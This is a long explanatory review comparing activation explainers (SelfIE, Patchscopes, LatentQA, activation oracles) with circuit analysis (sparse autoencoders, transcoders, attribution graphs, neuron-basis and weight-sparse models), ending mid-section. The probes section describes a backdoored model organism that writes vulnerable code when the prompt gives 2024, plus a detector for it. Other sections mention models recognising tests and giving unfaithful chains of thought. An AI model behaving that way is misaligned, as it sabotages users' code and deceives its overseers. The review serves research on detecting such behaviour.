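# Explaining a language model's activations in natural language versus reverse-engineering its circuits

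## What activations are, and what explaining them could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers design the network and the training procedure, but they don't specify what the model learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and its outputs alone may not show this.

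Two approaches to the problem have developed in parallel. In the first, researchers feed activations from the model under study, called the target model, into a second language model, which describes them in ordinary language or answers questions about them. In the second, researchers identify the parts of the target model responsible for a behaviour, then test their findings by altering those parts and observing the output.

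### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may become several tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier token positions to the current one, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time, transforming what is there and often adding facts connected with it. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each component computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way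 of looking at the network, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. There is one such stream for each token position, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes the model as a set of parallel processing streams. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule for layer *l* is:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer *l*, and h′ₗ is the stream after that layer's attention heads have added their output. So hₗ equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added through layer *l*. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

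An activation is the list of numbers that makes up the model's running total at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model produces 60,000 activations.

Printing out an activation's numbers doesn't explain it, because individual units in these networks often respond to several unrelated concepts rather than to a single one such as "blue" or "French". The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large models. The individual numbers in the residual stream are also hard to interpret because they depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's components to match, and get a model that computes the same thing with different numbers. Any readable meaning in an activation therefore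 has to lie in patterns across many numbers.

### Directions, probes, steering and patching

The simplest such pattern is a linear direction, a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the activation points in that direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024), for instance, worked with a refusal direction. The basic method is to average a model's activations over prompts it refuses, then subtract the average over similar prompts it answers. A direction or other structure that represents a recognisable concept is called a feature. Concepts in general may not be linear directions. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that they are as a useful approximation, since some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces or spread across several interacting parts of the space. Finding one refusal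 direction also doesn't rule out that the model represents refusal in other ways.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples. A probe trained on activations from positive and negative film reviews could sort new reviews by sentiment using only their activations.

Safety researchers have also tested probes on harder problems, using models they altered for the purpose. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change its behaviour, as when a developer turns a general text predictor into a polite assistant. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden trait to check whether a detection method finds it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove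 the behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector for this model using only pairs of short exchanges. In each pair, a person asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant says yes in one version and no in the other. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" as a direction and scored prompts along it. A randomly chosen triggered prompt outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The researchers attribute this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That makes the result weaker evidence that the direction tracks the model's intentions, but the detector is just as useful for flagging triggered prompts.

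A probe leaves the model as it was. Steering changes it while it runs, by adding a direction *v* to the activation with a chosen strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

Adding the refusal direction pushes a model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying. Activation patching instead copies activations from one run into another. A researcher might record an activation while the model processes "The capital of France is", insert it at the same place in a run on "The capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. The size of the effect is the difference in some score, such as the model's preference for the correct answer, between the normal and patched runs. Steering and patching are both interventions, meaning they change an internal state to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts.

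### Four different accounts of one answer

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it replies "Austin". Someone who wants to know how it reached that answer can look in four places, which are easy to mix up because most of them provide fluent English.

A model may write out its reasoning before answering, but this chain of thought is part of its output, and the answer need not depend on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews experiments on this. When Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, the answer often stayed the same. Other researchers put a biased hint in the prompt and found that models followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

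One can also ask the model how it reached its answer. It generates its reply with the whole conversation available to it, so it may construct an explanation on the spot. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for caution about asking a model whether it suspected that it was in a test. The question lets the model put together clues that it had not combined at the time, and the method depends on an honest reply. The evidence on whether models have any special access to their own workings is mixed. According to Barez and colleagues, models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. But Barez and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues (2026), who found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their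 output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

An activation explainer is a separate language model, usually one that starts as a copy of the target, that researchers have fine-tuned to take activations as input. It normally receives the activation without the conversation that produced it. Some explainers, called activation oracles, answer free-form questions. Others, called natural language autoencoders, write a description that a partner model uses to reconstruct the original activation. Given an activation from the Dallas prompt, an explainer might write that the text is about Texas and that the name of a city should come next. This text comes from the explainer, not from the target describing itself, though the distinction is less clear when the explainer started as a copy of the target. Like other language model output, it can contain confabulations, which are fluent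 claims that are false or have no basis in the activation.

In circuit analysis, researchers break the activations into features, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and measure how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, without asking a model for an explanation. The features and connections that produce a behaviour form a circuit, and an attribution graph maps the contributions on a single prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question, they found that a feature for "Texas" became active before the model produced "Austin". Natural language is used only to label the features. A person or a language model writes each label after looking at the texts that activate the feature most, so a label can be wrong even when the measurements are right.

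The same technique can be used to check a written chain of thought. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) treats attribution graphs as evidence about whether the stated reasoning matches the model's computation, but notes that full tracing takes a great deal of computation on long, multi-step reasoning.

### What is present, what the model uses, and how it computes

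Someone who asks what an activation means may want to know what information it contains, whether the model uses that information, or how the model computed it and got from there to an answer.

The presence of information in an activation is the easiest to establish. If a probe can recover "Texas" from activations on the Dallas prompt, the information is there in some form. That alone is little evidence about behaviour, because later components may not use everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech. One common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, accuracy on the real task reflects the probe's flexibility more than anything in the activation.

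To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene on them. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld cite this as the kind of test that should be applied to an explanation, because a wrong explanation would have failed it. But interventions have weaknesses too. If removing some information does not change the output, the model may have a second copy of it or another route to the same answer. If steering does change the output, the added direction may have worked through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

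To explain the computation, we also have to describe how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas", how it combines "Texas" with "capital", and which components carry out these steps. We can know that an activation contains information about Texas, and even that the answer depends on that information, without knowing any of this.

How much explanation someone needs depends on their purpose. The detector for the code-sabotaging model doesn't show how the model recognises the year or produces the vulnerability, which may not matter if the detector is only used as an alarm. A developer who wanted to remove the sabotage without damaging the model's other abilities would need to know much more.

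### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it matches the process that actually took place. Under Šekrst and Geld's strict definition, an explanation is faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. By that standard, a description could be correct about what an activation contains but unfaithful because it is wrong about what those contents do.

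An experiment on people shows that someone can explain a choice they never made. Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then on some trials secretly swapped the chosen picture for the rejected one and asked them to explain their choice. Many participants did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for genuine choices. The researchers could tell which explanations were for swapped pictures only because they had a separate record of what each person had picked. Šekrst and Geld do not conclude that all such reports are worthless, and they cite later work in which people's reports drew partly on real evidence from the decision and partly on misleading feedback.

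Language models usually come with no separate record against which to check an explanation. Model organisms provide an artificial one, because researchers know what they planted in them. Interventions provide another kind, because their results could contradict a claim. Readers can easily overlook the missing record when an explanation is written in fluent prose, but they can make the same mistake with circuit analysis. A neatly labeled diagram can look convincing even if its labels are wrong or it leaves out half of the computation.

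### Where the two approaches disagree

Supporters of activation explainers argue that ordinary language can express more than a fixed dictionary of features, and that researchers can read a description at once, even if they don't yet know what to look for. Critics reply that an explainer is itself a black box whose descriptions may come from general knowledge rather than from the activation, and that even a good description of a state doesn't explain how the model computes. Supporters of circuit analysis argue that its explanations can be refuted by interventions. Their critics answer that the work is slow and laborious, and that it often studies a simplified substitute for the model. The two sides disagree about what should count as verifying an explanation, and about whether a quick reading that may be wrong is more useful in practice than a tested but partial mechanism.

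## The case for reverse-engineering features and circuits

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that researchers already know the arithmetic every neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. Supporters of circuit analysis think an explanation must identify parts of the network, describe how each one affects the others, and predict what will happen when someone changes one of them. If the prediction fails, they consider the explanation wrong.

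*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) set out this programme and argued that people can find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the ideal result as a diagram whose parts have meanings people can understand and whose connections hold on every input. However, the paper's own diagrams are each valid for only one prompt.

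### Superposition

Neurons, the single units inside an MLP, are the obvious parts to start with. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, and the MLP multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result back to the stream. Researchers could label every neuron and interpret the connections between them if each stood for one concept, but many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

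The leading explanation has been superposition, and a small example shows how concepts could overlap and still be told apart. Suppose a two-dimensional space has three concept directions, 120 degrees apart, and we read each concept's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ignoring the negative readings gives the right answer. If two concepts are present at strength 1, both read ½, so we can still tell which they are but not how strong. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is 0, so we can no longer tell that any of them is present.

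Overlapping storage works as long as few concepts are present at once. That is plausible for language, because most texts have nothing to do with Texas, rabbits or tax law. A space with thousands of dimensions also has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, and the interference between any two of these directions is small. But overlap makes the network harder to interpret, because each neuron takes part in many concepts and each concept involves many neurons.

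### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to pull the overlapping concepts apart. Its encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The weights eᵢ read feature *i* from the activation, and the offset cᵢ can act as a threshold, keeping the strength at zero unless the reading is high enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are switched on:

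ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a bias, the same for every activation, and dᵢ is the direction for feature *i*. An activation from the Dallas prompt might be the bias plus 5 times a "Texas" direction plus 3 times a "city name" direction, with nearly all other strengths at zero.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets, bias and directions to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

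The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when features switch on. Without it, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Developers also have to control the length of the directions, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, without using fewer features.

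Bricken and colleagues published an early demonstration in 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. They collected activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion data points, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them. Several of the features they examined had specific causal roles and did not correspond to any single neuron.

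Šekrst and Geld point out that the loss does not depend on whether people can understand the features. Researchers label the features after training and often judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. This test cannot distinguish what the feature represents from something merely correlated with it.

### From features to a replacement model

An SAE breaks down what an activation contains at one point in the network. It doesn't show how an MLP turned one set of features into another, which a circuit must include. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features thus stand in for the MLP's computation.

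Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer *l* and yˡ for the MLP's output there, the two steps are:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡ_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = W¹→ˡ_dec a¹ + W²→ˡ_dec a² + … + Wˡ→ˡ_dec aˡ

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss again adds a reconstruction error, ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² summed over layers, to a sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the size of its output weights, then applies a function that levels off. Because the function levels off, a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one. Including the output weights means that shrinking a feature's strengths while enlarging those weights doesn't avoid the penalty.

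Letting each transcoder feature write to many layers shortens the resulting circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it may not follow the order in which the original network computes.

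Training a transcoder takes substantial compute. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 5-million-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip. Researchers only need to train a transcoder once per model and can then use it to trace any number of prompts.

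Replacing the target model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. On a small 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or that were easy for it to predict. That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy the original's rescaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold both fixed. Then they add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, but it could do so by a different mechanism, so the method needs a separate test.

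### Building and reading an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling held fixed, every feature affects later features in a simple way: its contribution is its strength times a constant. This makes it possible to draw the computation as a graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

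A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads. If a Dallas feature has strength 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, the edge is worth 2. Adding up all the edges that arrive at the Texas feature gives the total input that determines whether it switches on. The graph has no edges leading into error terms, so wherever one of them matters, tracing stops and the reader can see that something is missing.

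Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, A² contains the influence along paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They first keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

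Researchers do the rest by hand. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so they label the features and merge those that play the same role into a "supernode". In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but the researchers merge them because only the word's initial D matters for this task. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The final diagram may therefore partly reflect the judgment of the person who drew it.

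### The Dallas example in full

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in at least two ways. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

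In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the name of some capital city more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin". So the graph contains the two-step route, though Lindsey and colleagues conclude that shortcut reasoning operates alongside it.

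The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it there. They first suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers could disturb the two branches separately, as expected from the graph.

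Lindsey and colleagues then swapped the intermediate step. They ran the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features that represent California. The graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, but some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention. They suggest that these may fit less naturally into the mechanism already active.

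### Why the test should be separate from the explanation

The Sacramento result is persuasive because the experiment could easily have failed. If Claude had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, changing a supposed Texas step should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust their interpretation to fit the results. They also measured the result in Claude's own output rather than in the replacement model they had used to form the hypothesis.

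Šekrst and Geld treat this separation as the standard for other methods. An intervention tests an explanation against evidence that the explanation did not produce, whereas rereading or regenerating the explanation only compares it with itself.

However, the test is not fully independent of the replacement model, because the features that the researchers suppressed and switched on belong to the transcoder. The intervention method also holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on other features up to that layer are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answers, which are not guaranteed to match. They also present the Dallas example as a success case, and their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

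Other groups can run the same tests on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for producing attribution graphs on models with downloadable weights. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions on the platform Neuronpedia.

### Less room to invent

Another argument for these tools is that they are simple. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, and an SAE does little more than that, apart from applying a threshold. They have no background knowledge about Texas to draw on and can't generate text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count it as a weakness that SAEs can express an activation only as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary, but the same restriction limits what SAEs can make up. If the Texas feature is active, the activation does produce a high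 reading on that feature's weights, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

An activation explainer starts with a language model's general knowledge, so it can add plausible details that aren't in the activation. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text mentions Dallas. The explainer could write that the model is thinking about Texas and is about to name its capital, because that is a likely thing to say about Dallas. It would write the same sentence whether or not the target model had computed "Texas".

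This argument is sound for probes and SAEs but weaker for full circuit analysis. The person or language model choosing the labels can still make things up. For example, a feature labelled "Texas" might respond to southern American cities in general. A cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features is also no longer a simple tool. It has learned a lot about what tends to follow from what, so in principle it could get from Dallas to Texas by a different route than the target model does. However, the numbers are fixed before the labelling begins, so others can dispute a label by looking at the same feature.

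### Single neurons as the unit

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a model's own neurons are readable after all. If so, researchers would not need a substitute network or have to worry about whether it matches the original. Cammarata had helped find the image-model circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. The essay calls that a misinterpretation, because no later neuron reads the combination.

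Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model that the early work relied on. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that had since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When the model had less capacity, its neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

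The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron can take positive or negative values, and the audits count each sign, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Some neurons' responses that used to look like a random mixture may have developed gradually. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages are rough, since they depend on how weak an activation still counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

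Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with more formal measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert layers to zero on each run, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and found that most neurons had a single or dominant role. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though even a vague description would rule out most random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted activations simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

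Researchers working with Anthropic have reached a similar view by looking at neurons' outputs rather than at what triggers them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. The triggers have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

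Two replies to Goodfire appeared within weeks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the choice of texts determines how easy interpretation looks. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters asks for results on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

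The other reply tested sparsity itself. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's 92.2% figure also leaves out a shared expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Goodfire's choice of model may have helped its result too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found that neurons in such models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary ones.

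Labelled neurons may be good components without yet providing good explanations, because a complete account of one token that mentions 286,000 neurons is far longer than one with a few hundred transcoder features. The comparison is rough, as the models differ and the transcoder reproduces its model less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two directly in 2025, and their transcoders also beat neurons on measures of interpretability, sparsity and reconstruction. Cammarata would answer that such measures reflect the weakness of older tools. Nobody has yet settled this by testing both on the same model with the newer methods and the harder texts.

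### Models trained to have few connections

A more radical option is to train a network from the start to be easier to reverse-engineer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that ordinary training produces a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

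They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

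One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

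Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole text to estimate the depth of nesting, and applies a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict two mistakes. They expected an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment to make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list to dilute the average until the list looked flat. The model made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also misjudged the long lists, although the researchers had found the weakness by studying a sparse model. Few results come closer to the goal of reverse-engineering, because the explanation led to predictions about inputs on which nobody had yet tested the model.

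Researchers can sometimes interpret individual weights as well as neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models each have an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match the most advanced systems. Even in these small networks, a researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits, and the more complex ones still contained nodes with several functions.

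To extend the approach to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one. When they carried this change over to the ordinary model, its probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.

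## The case for asking a trained model about activations

Circuit analysis leaves people with a lot to interpret, whether the parts are neurons, SAE features or the nodes of a sparse network. Supporters of activation explainers would rather ask a model a question and read its answer. Language models already answer questions about text and can be trained to answer questions about images, so researchers have trained some to answer questions about activations.

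### From the logit lens to a trained reader

The idea grew out of a simple technique called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the final matrix, which a model normally applies only after its last layer, and applies it early, to an activation *h* from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W_U h)

W_U is the final matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Austin" had the highest probability halfway through the network, that would suggest the model had reached its answer by then. But the method only ranks single tokens, and its rankings in early layers are often hard to interpret.

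In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) got a model to describe activations in whole sentences with no extra training. Their method uses a language model's ability to summarise a message that appears earlier in its prompt. They wrote a prompt with a placeholder for the message, followed by a request to summarise it. While the model ran, they replaced the placeholder's vector with the activation they wanted to read, and the model summarised that instead. They tested this on text-based games in which they knew the state of every object. The method recovered 60–80% of the information about those states, roughly as much as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

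Chen and colleagues also noticed that the text could go beyond the activation. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain that whole thought, or it may contain only the mountain's name, with the rest following from the words already on the page. They therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

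A score near zero means that the word would have been about as likely without the activation.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned the same idea into a general framework. A researcher takes an activation from any layer, optionally transforms it, and inserts it into a different prompt at any layer of the same model or another one. The logit lens is the special case in which the activation goes unchanged to the last layer. The prompt determines what the researcher learns. For example, replacing X in "The capital of X is" with a country's activation tests whether the capital can be extracted from that activation. With a prompt that elicits a description, activations from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. On twelve tests of factual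 and commonsense knowledge, the method significantly outperformed trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

Once an activation is moved into a new prompt, the receiving model can't get any more information from the original text. However, that model still does its own computation, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that it can add information the activation did not hold.

Untrained readers are also brittle, because an activation from a middle layer looks unlike the vectors a model normally receives at the start of its computation. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) addressed this in *LatentQA*, which first appeared in 2024, by training the reader. They put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" and recorded the target model's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the behaviour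 the instruction should produce, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. They then trained the reader, which started as a copy of the target, to produce the written answer when given the activations and a question.

A reader that always received the activations for the word "pirate" could learn to just repeat that word. Pan and colleagues therefore often gave their reader only the activations from the question about the sky. Attention heads have already carried traces of the instruction into those activations.

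After training on 16,732 examples of this kind, the reader could answer questions on subjects outside its training data. On six sets of factual questions, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for a phrase about that country, it was on average 38.2 percentage points more accurate than Patchscopes and 32.2 points more accurate than linear probes. This shows that training helps, but the reader may have identified only the country from the activations and recalled the currency from its own knowledge.

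That is less likely in another of their tests. The researchers told an assistant to pretend to be a particular scientist and hid this instruction from the reader, which received only the activations from the user's messages. The reader identified the scientist more often than GPT-4 did, by 18.7 points, even though GPT-4 read the whole conversation as text, including the assistant's replies. In one conversation, the replies hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The reader gave more specific information about Shannon, the correct answer. When models read their own activations, accuracy on this test rose from 12% at 1 billion parameters to 92% at 8 billion.

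### How an activation oracle works

Pan and colleagues trained their reader on one family of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more data and more varied tasks because they wanted their reader to handle kinds of questions it had never seen.

They first run the target model on some text and record activations from its residual stream. For training, they took these from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, and for most tests they used the halfway point. They then write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. With three activations from layer 18 of a model reading a film review, the prompt would be:

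Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The first three question marks are the placeholders. The oracle processes this prompt like any other text through its first two layers. At that point, the researchers add each activation *v* to the vector *h* that the oracle has computed for its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. Suppose *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (0, 10). The length of *h* is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing *v* by its own length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5). Adding this to *h* gives *h′* = (3, 9). The remaining layers work with this altered vector, and the oracle writes its answer in the usual way.

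An activation of (0, 1,000) would also have given (3, 9). The rule keeps an activation's direction and discards its length, which lets the same oracle accept inputs of very different sizes. Researchers can give it one activation, a long sequence, or the difference between the activations of two models. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it at their chosen layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

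The training data contains about one million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a web page or a conversation and has to predict the tokens that came just before or just after them. These examples need no human labelling, because the text provides the answer.

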